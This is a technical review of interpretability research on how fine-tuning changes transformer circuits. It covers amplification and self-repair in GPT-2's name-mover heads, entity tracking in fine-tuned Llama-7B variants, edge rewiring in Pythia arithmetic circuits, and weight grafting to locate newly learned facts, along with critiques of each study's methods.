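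Chhabra and colleagues also removed whole groups of original heads and found that the logit difference changed more in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. They take this as evidence that the groups had become more capable. However, they compared absolute changes, and the logit difference itself had more than tripled by the third epoch, so the groups could account for the same share of it as before, or even a smaller one.

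The effect is less clear when the training data do not contain the task. In GPT-2 models that others had fine-tuned, the logit difference was 5.39 after training on instructions, 4.5 on mathematics papers and 3.46 on Wikipedia text. The first two are above the base model's value and the third is slightly below it, so general fine-tuning doesn't always amplify this circuit.

### Growing self-repair at head 9.9

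In an appendix, Chhabra and colleagues measured how self-repair changes as training goes on. They took name mover 9.9 and used a definition from Rushing and Nanda. Let $d$ be the head's direct effect on the logit difference in the intact model, and $e$ the drop in the logit difference when the head is ablated. Self-repair is the part of the direct effect that the ablation fails to remove:

$$r=d-e.$$

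If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right answer's score and ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up for about 0.3. This approximation works when the head contributes almost nothing to the right answer after ablation.

The self-repair of head 9.9 rose roughly linearly with training time until its behaviour shifted abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens the model's ability to repair itself. They describe their work as an initial investigation of one head, and hypothesize that the effect occurs because dropout and amplification create more backup name movers.

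The result matters because ablation effects before and after fine-tuning are comparable only if the rest of the model compensates to the same degree. Write $\rho=r/d$ for the share of the head's direct effect that gets repaired, so that

$$e=(1-\rho)\,d.$$

Suppose fine-tuning triples the direct effect of the head in the example. What an ablation shows then depends on $\rho$.

| | Direct effect | Share repaired | Self-repair | Ablation effect |
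|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.5 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After, same share repaired | 1.5 | 60% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| After, larger share repaired | 1.5 | 90% | 1.35 | 0.15 |

In the last row the head is three times as strong as before, yet ablating it does less damage. A researcher comparing ablation effects would conclude that the head had become less important. In general, with subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after, the ablation effect grows only if

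$$\frac{d_1}{d_0}>\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho_1}.$$

This condition is hard to meet when $\rho$ is already high, as it is in GPT-2 small. In the experiments of Gong and colleagues, the three name movers had an average direct contribution of 0.84 and an average ablation effect of 0.10, so $\rho$ was about 88%. If fine-tuning raised it to 94%, a name mover would have to double its direct contribution to keep the same ablation effect.

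The table also shows a weakness in the measurement. Self-repair rises in both rows after fine-tuning, although in the first the model compensates for the same share of the direct effect as before. Chhabra and colleagues measured $r$, not $\rho$, and every logit difference in the model was growing, so some increase in self-repair was to be expected. Dividing $r$ by the direct effect at each checkpoint would show whether the model had become more redundant or its logit differences had only grown.

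If $\rho$ did rise, the stronger negative name movers could explain it at least as well as an increase in the number of backups. A backup that turns into a name mover, as 10.10 did, already writes the answer in the intact model, so it may have less to add when 9.9 is removed. That would reduce self-repair unless other backups took its place. Stronger negative name movers could increase self-repair, because the more they suppress the right answer in the intact model, the more that answer gains when the suppression weakens. This would fit the counterweight account of Ahmad and colleagues.

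### Corrupting the circuit and restoring it

Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small on three corrupted versions of the sentences. In the first, a random name replaces the right answer, as in "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" when the prompt mentions only Mark and Rebecca. A test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the resulting damage, because after three epochs the model still gave the right answer to a sample sentence. But the logit of that answer, "Mary", was only 21.70, compared with 21.40 for "Elizabeth", who does not appear in the prompt. The name movers had stopped copying the right name, and the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from "John", now steered them away from both names.

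The second version repeats the subject, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average logit difference had gone from 3.55 to −11.06. Head 9.9 now promoted the repeated name, and the negative name movers had switched to suppressing it. Chhabra and colleagues find this switch surprising and suggest that the two kinds of head are intertwined. A simple explanation is copy suppression. A head that suppresses whichever name the model is about to predict will switch targets when the name movers do, so fine-tuning could change its behaviour without changing its weights.

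In the third version, a new name replaces the second mention of the subject, so no name occurs twice before the answer. This did not significantly change the mechanism, perhaps because there was no repeated name for the repetition-detecting heads to respond to.

Chhabra and colleagues conclude that corruption is localised, because most of the damage appeared in heads that belonged to the circuit. To support this, they copied each head's attention pattern, one head at a time, from the corrupted model into the original and recorded the change in the logit difference. Most heads outside the circuit had little effect, with a few exceptions, including 8.11, which had begun to copy the repeated name. But a head whose change matters only in combination with another would also have had little effect, so the test may make the damage look more concentrated than it is.

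Retraining on the correct sentences restored performance on the task within a few epochs. Chhabra and colleagues call this neuroplasticity and say that the model relearned its original mechanisms. The circuits they found afterwards had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96% and included some new heads. Three epochs on the same sentences also raised an undamaged model from 3.56 to 11.56, so quick recovery doesn't by itself show that the old mechanism survived in the weights. It would help to know how quickly the model recovers if the name movers are reset to random weights before retraining.

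The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The measure is the probability of later years minus that of earlier ones. It was 95% after three epochs of ordinary training, −97% after three epochs on reversed examples, and 94% after retraining. Chhabra and colleagues found the circuit with EAP-IG this time. But the damage took a different form. Most of the attention heads dropped out of the circuit, and the MLP blocks switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones.

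### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how fine-tuning on arithmetic improved a model's ability to recall which object is in which box. The prompt lists seven objects in lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ...") and ends with "Box F contains the". Llama-7B, which Meta released in 2023, names the right object 66% of the time. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, two versions fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, reach 82%, although that data contained no boxes. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, while Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B by updating all the weights. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations, scores 67%.

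To find the circuit, they used path patching on 300 prompts, searching only among attention heads and keeping all MLP blocks. This gave 90 heads. They then removed the heads that added less than 1% to the circuit's performance in a greedy test, which left 72. These heads form four groups. Structure readers collect information about the box and the words around it, position detectors compute the right object's position in the list, position transmitters carry this position to the end of the prompt, and value fetchers use it to find the object and copy its name.

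Prakash and colleagues checked these roles by patching between prompts with different objects and boxes. If the patched heads carry a position, the model should name whatever object is at that position in the new prompt, even though that is the wrong answer there. Patching the position detectors and transmitters had this effect in all four models. Only the role of the structure readers remained unclear. So the base and fine-tuned models solve the task in broadly the same way, which overlap between lists of heads could not have established.

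They then ran the 72-head circuit in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of each head outside the circuit with its average. They also searched for circuits from scratch in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, and found one with 175 heads in each. The table gives the accuracy of each circuit in each model.

| Circuit found in | Heads | Run in Llama-7B | Run in Goat-7B | Run in FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
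| Llama-7B | 72 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Goat-7B | 175 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FLoat-7B | 175 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Full model | – | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The top row is good evidence that the old circuit survived fine-tuning. In the arithmetic-tuned models, the circuit recovers 88% to 89% of the full model's accuracy, and it is more accurate there than the whole of Llama-7B.

The evidence that fine-tuning inserted new components is weaker. Path patching ranks heads but does not set a cutoff. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads for Llama-7B and 200 for each of the other two models, so much of the growth from 72 to 175 heads may come from those starting numbers. Compared with the 72-head circuit, the larger Goat circuit raises accuracy by 0.08 in Goat-7B and by 0.11 in the untuned Llama-7B, so many of its additional heads must have been useful before any arithmetic training. The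 evidence for new components is stronger in FLoat-7B, whose own larger circuit adds 0.10 to accuracy there and 0.03 in Llama-7B.

Prakash and colleagues describe the larger circuits as approximate supersets of the original. Of the 72 original heads, 54 reappear in the same group in the Goat circuit. Another five, originally value fetchers, are listed there as position transmitters, which act at the same place in the prompt, so 59 is a fairer count. The other 13 are absent, although the new circuit had room for more than twice as many heads as the original. They may have stopped mattering, or the search may have replaced them with other heads that perform the same function.

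### Patching from one model into another

To find the source of the improvement, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They gave Llama-7B and Goat-7B the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat-7B. Patching the value fetchers raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of Goat-7B, and patching the position transmitters also improved it substantially. The results for FLoat-7B were similar. The method could easily have failed, because Goat-7B might have encoded information differently from Llama-7B.

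The experiment shows that the better answers can reach the output through the value fetchers, but not that fine-tuning improved these heads themselves. Their outputs depend on everything upstream, and since they write the answer more or less directly, copying these outputs from a better model comes close to copying the answer. The improvement from patching the position transmitters suggests that part of the gain arises earlier. Exchanging weights instead of activations would help separate changes in the heads from changes upstream. Patching in the opposite direction, from Llama-7B into Goat-7B, would show whether Goat-7B depends on the improved outputs or has another way to produce the answer.

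Another result from Prakash and colleagues suggests that it does have one. They tested completeness by removing each group from the circuit and from the full model. The accuracies for the value fetchers were as follows.

| Model | Value fetchers removed | Full model, intact | Full model without them | Circuit without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 40 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Goat-7B | 68 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
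| FLoat-7B | 68 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Without its value fetchers, Llama-7B does little better than picking one of the seven objects at random, which would give an accuracy of 0.14. The fine-tuned models keep half or more of their accuracy, even with more heads removed. Prakash and colleagues suggest that backup heads, or heads their search missed, are responsible, but they did not look for them. The change is in the same direction as at head 9.9, in a larger model and on another task. The comparison is only suggestive, because a different set of heads was removed from each model. Removing the same set from all three, such as the union of the three groups, would make it fairer.

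Cross-model patching could not have revealed such a change, because a backup component that is inactive in the intact fine-tuned model contributes nothing when its activations are copied into Llama-7B.

### Nodes and edges in arithmetic circuits

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, chose tasks that the base model does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 to 5,000 examples per dataset and a fifth of each held back for testing and circuit analysis. With LoRA, accuracy on addition and subtraction of numbers up to 300 rose from 18.3% to as much as 80.5%, and on completing number sequences from 15.7% to 92.7%.

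They extracted a circuit from the base model and from each of ten later checkpoints, using EAP-IG and always keeping 5% of the edges. To measure change, they counted the nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between one checkpoint and the next, divided by the number in the initial circuit, and averaged over the $n$ steps:

$$\Delta_S=\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\frac{\Delta s_{t\to t+1}}{S_0}.$$

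In the three tasks that Wang, Hu and colleagues highlight, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes with full fine-tuning, with two other parameter-efficient methods, and in models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganises connections, and contrast this with the two studies above, in which, they say, circuits only gain some components.

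Edges would normally change more than nodes even if nothing important had happened. A head stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does. If it has two selected edges and each independently has a 30% chance of dropping out, the head drops out only 9% of the time. The two low-overlap subgraphs that Chen, Jin and colleagues found in an unchanged model showed the same pattern, though their search was designed to avoid reusing edges.

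Fixing the circuit's size at 5% also affects the result, because whenever one edge enters the circuit, another has to leave. Wang, Hu and colleagues therefore couldn't have observed a circuit that kept all its old edges and added new ones, which is the pattern they attribute to earlier work. Prakash and colleagues, by contrast, allowed their circuit to more than double in size.

Some of the change must still come from training, because it shrank from checkpoint to checkpoint as accuracy levelled off and was concentrated in the middle layers. Wang, Hu and colleagues also used the edge changes to improve training. They gave more LoRA capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most, and compared this with giving the same capacity to five random layers. The chosen layers gave 82.7% on addition and subtraction up to 300, against 77.5% for the random ones, and 92.2% against 81.7% on number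 sequences. On multiplication and division the results were almost equal, at 96.0% and 95.5%. This suggests that the changed edges are some indication of which layers the task needs. However, the chosen layers also had their own learning rates, and the published settings list none for the random control, so the choice of layers may not explain the whole gain.

The study lacks a baseline for the amount of edge change. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured how much the circuit varies when they alter 10% to 90% of the prompts, but they compared this with a randomly initialised model, not with the change over training. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable comparison for anchoring, the tendency of a model's estimates to shift towards a number in the prompt. Base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66% of their top edges, while the circuits for low and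 high numbers within a single model shared 66% to 71%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the selected edges only slightly more than switching between low and high numbers did.

### Strengthened or rewired?

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, and could both be true of one model, because they rest on different criteria for whether a circuit is the same. Prakash and colleagues call the entity-tracking circuit the same after fine-tuning because the old heads still work in the new model and have the same roles. Wang, Hu and colleagues call theirs a new circuit because different edges have the highest scores. If their node measure is applied to the entity-tracking circuits, comparing only the start and end of fine-tuning, it shows a very large change. Between Llama-7B and Goat-7B, 13 heads left and 116 entered, which together equal 179% of the original 72.

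Starting accuracy probably matters too, as Wang, Hu and colleagues argue. GPT-2 small already named Mary before fine-tuning, so the circuits found before and after were for the same behaviour. A circuit that is faithful to a base model that gets 18% of its sums right mostly reproduces wrong answers. A circuit from a model that gets 80% right produces a different behaviour, so one would expect more of the edges to differ. Entity tracking does not fit this explanation neatly, because Llama-7B had plenty of room to improve and its old circuit still survived. That may be because the training data were about something other than entity tracking.

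The three comparisons differ in task, starting accuracy, training data, model and search method, so they can't show which of these differences explains their different conclusions. In the greater-than experiment, Chhabra and colleagues found the circuits with EAP-IG and still saw amplification, so automated search doesn't always lead to a conclusion of rewiring. However, they judged the circuits by their diagrams and their components' outputs, and did not count changed edges.

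Wang, Hu and colleagues report only how well each checkpoint's own circuit reproduces that checkpoint's behavior. The most informative missing experiment is to run the base model's arithmetic circuit inside the fine-tuned model, as the other two groups did with their circuits. If the base circuit's edges retained most of the fine-tuned model's accuracy, fine-tuning would have strengthened the old circuit here too, regardless of the edge counts. If they didn't, the case for rewiring would be much stronger.

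The size of a circuit is also weak evidence of what fine-tuning changed. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) compared circuits found by the same EAP-IG procedure with and without ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on short-answer tasks, and the fine-tuned circuits were about half as large. In entity tracking, by contrast, the circuit grew. A search that stops at the smallest adequate circuit can return a smaller one after fine-tuning because a single route has become strong enough to perform the task alone, even if the other routes are still there.

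### Which studies tested for redundancy

Chhabra and colleagues tested for redundancy most thoroughly. They knocked out the name movers to find backups in the fine-tuned model, tested completeness by removing whole classes of heads, and measured self-repair. Their claim that old mechanisms grew stronger rests partly on attention patterns and direct contributions, which do not depend on how well other heads compensate. But their estimate of what the new heads add and their claim that corruption is confined to the circuit both depend on that compensation.

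Prakash and colleagues tested completeness and found a gap, but did not search for the heads behind it. Redundancy doesn't undermine their finding that the old circuit still works after fine-tuning, because that finding concerns only sufficiency. But it casts doubt on the claim that fine-tuning added components, since a search can miss a head that was already there if other heads can replace it. It also limits what cross-model patching can show about the source of the improvement, because a second route may have improved unnoticed.

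Wang, Hu and colleagues tested their circuits for faithfulness and stability, but neither test detects redundancy. As in the two-path example, training that strengthens one path can lower the EAP-IG score of another whose weights have not changed. Because the circuit keeps a fixed number of edges, those of the second path may then drop out. The conclusion that fine-tuning reorganises edges therefore requires some evidence that the edges that dropped out had lost their function.

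In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were largely not the ones with the most important components. That may be right, but they measured importance only in the fine-tuned model, using gradient attribution at the unaltered input. If training had built a second working route in the layers that changed most, this method would probably miss it. Patching the selected edges did much more damage than patching random ones, which confirms that the selected edges matter but does not show whether the edges the method left out matter too.

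## Newly taught facts retrieved by two routes

The studies of arithmetic and entity tracking searched each model for a circuit, or copied activations from one model into another. Neither method shows directly which of the changed weights produce the new behaviour. In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) swapped the weights themselves, using models that had learned invented facts about films. They wanted to know whether a model retrieves such a fact when it reads the name the fact is about, or only when it has to give the answer. They concluded that either can happen, and that sometimes one is enough. The later version of the paper, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (ICLR 2026), asks whether models implement "multiple redundant heuristics". Nief and colleagues' own figures suggest that the two routes mostly depend on each other, and that the clearest signs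 of redundancy involve words between the name and the answer.

### From static to dynamic grafting

*Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* uses a static grafting method, in which a single small mask $\gamma$ selects the fine-tuned weights for the whole prompt. The mask can select any individual parameters, even if they don't form a head or a layer. Panigrahi and colleagues used encoder-only models, which read a whole text at once and do not generate it word by word.

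Nief and colleagues object that static grafting can't isolate a mechanism that acts only on certain tokens, and that it shows the selected weights are sufficient but not that they are necessary. The second objection seems too strong, because one can test necessity by grafting everything outside the mask, which amounts to reverting the selected weights, and checking whether the skill disappears. Redundancy causes a different problem. If either of two sets of weights could supply the skill, scoring smaller masks higher favors leaving one set out, and the mask then identifies only the other.

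Dynamic grafting lets the choice of weights vary with the token. For component $c$ at token position $t$, the model uses

$$\tilde\theta_c(t)=\begin{cases}\theta_c^{\text{base}} & \text{if }\gamma_c(t)=0,\\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if }\gamma_c(t)=1.\end{cases}$$

A component here can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one weight matrix.

To see how this differs from activation patching, let $x$ be the residual stream entering a layer of the base model, and $x'$ the stream entering the same layer of the fine-tuned model. Let $f_0$ and $f_1$ be what the base and fine-tuned versions of the layer add to the stream, ignoring what attention reads from other positions.

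| Intervention on the base model | Stream after the layer |
|---|---|
| None | $x+f_0(x)$ |
| Patch the whole stream | $x'+f_1(x')$ |
| Patch the layer's output | $x+f_1(x')$ |
| Graft the layer's weights | $x+f_1(x)$ |

Patching the whole stream replaces $x$ with everything the fine-tuned model had computed by that point. If an earlier layer retrieved the fact, the patch delivers it even if this layer contributed nothing. Patching only the layer's output keeps $x$, but $f_1(x')$ may still contain a fact that came from upstream. The same problem affects the value fetchers in Llama-7B, whose outputs Prakash and colleagues copied from a better model. In the last row, the fine-tuned layer receives $x$ from the base model. The graft changes the stream by $f_1(x)-f_0(x)$, so any improvement must come from how training changed this layer, although later layers may be needed to use it.

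### One prompt, token by token

One of the invented facts is that Sarah Alexander and Annette O'Toole, both real actors, starred together in a film called *The Day*. The test prompt is "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with", and the model should continue with "Annette". A test of whether reading the name is enough goes as follows:

1. Process "Sarah Alexander" with the fine-tuned weights in every layer. Each layer stores keys and values, the vectors through which later tokens can read from this position.
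2. Switch back to the base weights and process "starred in a movie". These tokens can attend to the stored vectors.
3. Process "with", still using the base weights, and read off the probabilities for the next token.
4. Count the answer as correct if the first token of "Annette" is among the five most probable.

If this works, the fine-tuned weights must have added information about Annette O'Toole to the representation of Sarah Alexander, and the base model must be able to use it. Nief and colleagues call this route enrichment. The test for the other route, recall, uses the base weights for everything through "movie" and the fine-tuned weights only for the last token, "with". The representation of Sarah Alexander then contains nothing from the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned weights at the last token have to supply the fact.

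The routes are defined by where in the prompt the fine-tuned weights act, so they may share parameters. In principle, the same late MLP block could retrieve the fact at both positions, and reverting that block at every position would then disable both routes.

### Models and training data

Nief and colleagues used four models with between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B. Llama has the fewest layers, 16, and GPT-2 XL the most, 48. The three datasets covered invented films with real actors, invented films with invented actors, and real films with their actors shuffled. For each dataset, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of film details and inserted them into ten templates, of which five were article-style, two were short questions with answers and three were short statements. This gave just under 10,000 training examples per dataset. The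 results were similar for all three, even though the shuffled data contradicted facts the models may already have known. The figures below are for invented films with real actors.

The prompt about Sarah Alexander ends in a preposition that belongs to the verb "starred", so a success at the last token could be due to the word or to its position. Nief and colleagues therefore also used the form "Q: Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt? A: An actor named", where the last token is "named" and the relation comes earlier. The results were similar, which suggests that the position matters more than the word. However, this second prompt is very close to one of the training templates, so it is a weak test of new wording.

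### What each position contributes

The table gives results for the prompt ending in "with". The name is the first actor's, and the middle is all the tokens between the name and the last token.

| Positions with fine-tuned weights | Gemma | Llama | Pythia | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Below GPT-2 XL | Below GPT-2 XL | Below GPT-2 XL | 28% |
| Last token | 53% | Fairly strong | Weak | Weak |
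| Name and last token | Nearly full | Nearly full | Nearly full | Nearly full |
| Name and middle | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Well above 0 |
| Middle and last token | No gain over last token | Some gain | Large gain | Large gain |
| Middle | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

"Nearly full" means close to the accuracy of the fully fine-tuned model, which is 100% for Gemma. So fine-tuned weights at the name and the last token together are enough for nearly full accuracy in all four models. At least one of these two positions is necessary, because fine-tuned weights at the middle tokens alone do no better than the base model.

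Having two routes doesn't make them redundant. If they were, reverting the last token to its base weights would do little harm, because enrichment would still deliver the answer. But in the fourth row of results, the correct name almost never reaches the top five in Gemma, Llama or Pythia after this change, even though every other token keeps its fine-tuned weights.

In Gemma, grafting the last token raises accuracy by about 53 percentage points, and reverting it lowers accuracy by nearly 100. The interaction between the last token and the rest of the prompt is about +0.47, by the identity from the two-path example, whereas redundancy would have made it negative. The last token is enough by itself on roughly half of the prompts, and on most of the others the name is needed too.

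Llama seems to follow the same pattern. Recall alone works fairly well, but not as well as the two routes together, and accuracy collapses when the last token is reverted.

In Pythia, the last token is just as necessary but achieves much less alone. It does well with fine-tuned weights at the name, and much better than alone with fine-tuned weights at the middle tokens. As a logic gate, this is roughly

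$$\text{last token AND (name OR middle)}.$$

There is redundancy in this formula, but it is between the name and the middle tokens, and enrichment and recall are joined by AND.

Nief and colleagues correctly say that either pathway alone can be sufficient, meaning that it is sufficient for some prompts in some models. The 53% for Gemma is impressive, but a route can be sufficient on half of the prompts even if no second route could replace it on any of them.

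The results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When Nief and colleagues included the film title, as in "Sarah Alexander starred in *The Day* with", fine-tuned weights at the title alone were not enough, but fine-tuned weights at both the title and the last token helped in all four models. The title can apparently substitute in part for the name, which makes sense because either one identifies the film. Using fine-tuned weights at the title as well as the name helped GPT-2 XL, barely changed the results for Llama and Pythia, and made Gemma worse. If fine-tuned weights at one more position can reduce accuracy, a failed graft does not prove that the positions lack the fact.

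### The extra route in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL is the only model that often gives the right answer when every token except the last has fine-tuned weights. The last token runs on base weights, so it must be receiving the fact in a form it can use. Enriching the name explains part of this, since fine-tuned weights on the name alone produce the right answer 28% of the time. Nief and colleagues suggest that tokens between the name and the end can also extract the fact from the enriched name and pass it on, but they do not explore this route.

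Their hypothesis does not explain all the results in the table. In both GPT-2 XL and Pythia, fine-tuned middle tokens also help a great deal when the name has its base weights and is not enriched. The middle tokens can't be extracting the fact from the name in that case, so they may be recalling it themselves, as the last token does, or preparing something that makes recall easier. Grafting individual middle tokens, and individual layers at those tokens, would help to show which.

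The results for GPT-2 XL resemble a system that works whenever any two of three parts are fine-tuned. Let $N$, $M$ and $L$ be the name, the middle and the last token, and suppose that accuracy is exactly 1 with any two of them and 0 with fewer. If the middle tokens have base weights, the interaction between name and last token is

$$v(N,L)-v(N)-v(L)+v(\varnothing)=1-0-0+0=+1,$$

so both are needed. If the middle tokens have fine-tuned weights, it is

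$$v(N,M,L)-v(N,M)-v(M,L)+v(M)=1-1-1+0=-1,$$

so either is enough. The same two positions are complementary in one setting and redundant in the other, and a researcher who ran only one of the two tests would be confident of the wrong general answer. The real model is less clear-cut. But two routes can only be called redundant relative to what the rest of the model is doing, and in a comparison of two models "the rest" can have base weights or fine-tuned ones.

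### The weights behind recall

Grafting every layer at the last token does not show which weights hold the fact, because training also taught the models the format of the task, for example that an actor's name should follow "with". To separate the fact from the format, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually cannot answer when asked who starred with B. They trained a task model on sentences that always put one actor before the other, such as Tom Cruise before Josh Hartnett, and a relation model on sentences in both orders. When the prompt starts with Josh Hartnett, both models have learned the names and the format, but only the relation model has learned the answer.

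They then grafted parts of the relation model into the task model at the last token. Leaving out the normalisation steps, a layer turns its input $x$ into

$$x+\text{Attn}(x)\,O+\text{FFN}\big(x+\text{Attn}(x)\,O\big),$$

where FFN is the MLP block and the output projection $O$ turns what attention has collected into something the stream can use. In Gemma and Llama, grafting $O$ and the MLP blocks worked almost as well as grafting all the attention weights and the MLP blocks. The last quarter of the layers accounted for most of the effect. Leaving out $O$ lowered top-5 accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama, which surprised Nief and colleagues. Recall in GPT-2 XL and Pythia was much weaker, so the localisation holds for two models only.

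A further experiment used a hybrid of three models. Most of the prompt ran on the base model. At the last token, the later half of the layers used the task model's attention weights with the relation model's output projections and MLP blocks. Recall worked well only if the hybrid also used the task model's attention weights at the name. Nief and colleagues conclude that recall requires task-specific attention at the name. This conclusion may be too strong, because Gemma reached 53% in the earlier test with only base weights before the last token. But the last token in that test had all of the fine-tuned model's weights, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

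This makes the two routes harder to separate. The task model's attention weights seem to put the name into a form that the last token can use. They are unlikely to have added the answer itself, because the task model never learned, in the order tested, that Josh Hartnett's co-star was Tom Cruise. The same effect may explain some of the benefit of fine-tuning the name in the earlier tests. If so, the two positions can depend on each other even if the last token alone supplies the fact.

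The results also differ from those of knockout experiments that Nief and colleagues cite, in which removing attention hurt fact retrieval more than removing MLP blocks did. These findings need not conflict, because a knockout removes everything a component does, including moving the actor's name to the end of the prompt, which the base model could already do. Exchanging weights between the task model and the relation model tests only what differs between them, so it is more relevant to the question of what fine-tuning changed.

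### What counts as retrieving a fact

Nief and colleagues chose top-5 accuracy because the prompts are open-ended. After "starred in a movie with", a model might reasonably continue with "the", and it can split the same name into tokens in several ways. But the measure is lenient. They list probabilities for five randomly chosen prompts in which Gemma used fine-tuned weights only at the last token. The right name is in the top five for four of them but ranks first for only one. In another of the four, the model gives "John" 90.1% and the correct "Uta" 0.8%.

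Some wrong answers also recur across these samples, with "Tyne", "Hilary" and "Elle" each appearing in at least two of the five lists. The graft may partly restore a general preference for names in the training data, which would sometimes put the right name in the top five by chance. Scoring each list against the answers to other prompts would show how much of the 53% this explains.

The measure may be too strict for enrichment. In one example, with fine-tuned weights only at the name, Gemma gives "a" 36.5%, "an" 15.1% and "the" 9.1%, followed by the correct "Robert" at 1.6%, well ahead of every other name. The fact has reached the output, but the base weights at the last token still make an article more likely. If two more function words had ranked above "Robert", the same result would have counted as a failure. So some of the collapse after reverting the last token may be a loss of format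 rather than of the fact. A fairer test would use the relation model's weights at the name and the task model's weights everywhere else. If the right name then appeared, enrichment would be a stronger alternative to recall than the table suggests.

The choice of cut-off also affects how independent the routes look. With a stricter cut-off, the overall pattern was the same but each route alone was weaker. This would be expected if both routes raise the score of the right name and the cut-off determines whether one route's contribution is enough. Measuring the logit difference between the right actor and another actor from the training data would avoid the cut-off and most of the problem with articles.

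### Heavier training and real articles

The main experiments used fairly aggressive fine-tuning, and Nief and colleagues noticed that the models were forgetting other things. They repeated the tests on Gemma with a learning rate ten times lower, no weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 10,000 additional examples from web text and film reviews. The pattern was the same, but each route alone was weaker. A route's ability to work alone may therefore result partly from training the model on the same facts for ten epochs.

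Nief and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five machine-written paraphrases of each. Fine-tuned weights at the name and the last token again recovered nearly all of the performance, while fine-tuned weights at only the remaining positions did no better than the base model. Each route alone recovered some of the performance, but so much less than with the synthetic data that they also reported top-50 accuracy. Twenty films are a small sample, and Gemma's original training data may have included some information about them published before their release. Still, as with the gentler training, single routes were weaker under more realistic conditions.

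All of these tests use hybrid models that were never trained as a whole. Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing the features of two models sometimes makes the hybrid uncertain, so it predicts common words such as "the". Low accuracy after a graft can therefore mean either that the grafted positions lack the fact or that the two sets of weights work poorly together. High accuracy is easier to interpret, because a mismatch is unlikely to produce the right actor's name by accident. The firmest result is therefore that the name and last token together are sufficient, while the apparent weakness of enrichment alone is less certain.

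They tried only a small part of the possible grafts. If each word of "Sarah Alexander starred in a movie with" is one token, Gemma's 18 layers give $18\times7=126$ choices between base and fine-tuned weights, and so $2^{126}$ combinations, even without dividing layers into their matrices. They also tested only simple facts that a model can retrieve in a single step. Even a complete map of retrieval would not settle where a fact can be changed, since Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, succeeded by editing weights outside the location that existing methods had identified.

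## Training and editing that succeed outside the located circuit

Researchers often test a claim about where a behaviour sits by altering that component and checking whether the behaviour changes as intended. They count success as evidence for the claim, but the same alteration might have worked just as well elsewhere. Even if a behaviour can be installed in many places, a particular trained model may store it in only one, in which case the model has no redundancy for that behaviour.

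In the two-path example, $y=\min(1,a+b)$. Suppose the base model instead starts with $a=b=0$, so it lacks the behaviour. Training can produce the behaviour by raising $a$ to 1, $b$ to 1, or both.

| Path trained | Intact | Without A | Without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows show that either path can acquire the behaviour, but each of those models loses it when the trained path is removed. Only the model in the last row has redundant paths. A researcher who trains A alone and B alone, in separate runs, still doesn't know which of the three models ordinary fine-tuning would produce. Weight grafting is more informative because all the grafted weights come from one trained model.

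### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Causal tracing applies denoising to factual recall. In one example, GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers) gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92 after the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens cuts this to 0.001. The tracing effect is the share of the probability that returns when the researcher restores the clean outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token.

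Averaged over many facts, such effects peak in the early to middle layers, which is why the editing method ROME edits a layer in that range by default. ROME makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where ROME can best change it. They edited each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew at nine different layers, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

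Causal tracing effects added almost nothing to predictions of edit success. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the edit success score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with larger tracing effects at that layer (a correlation of −0.13).

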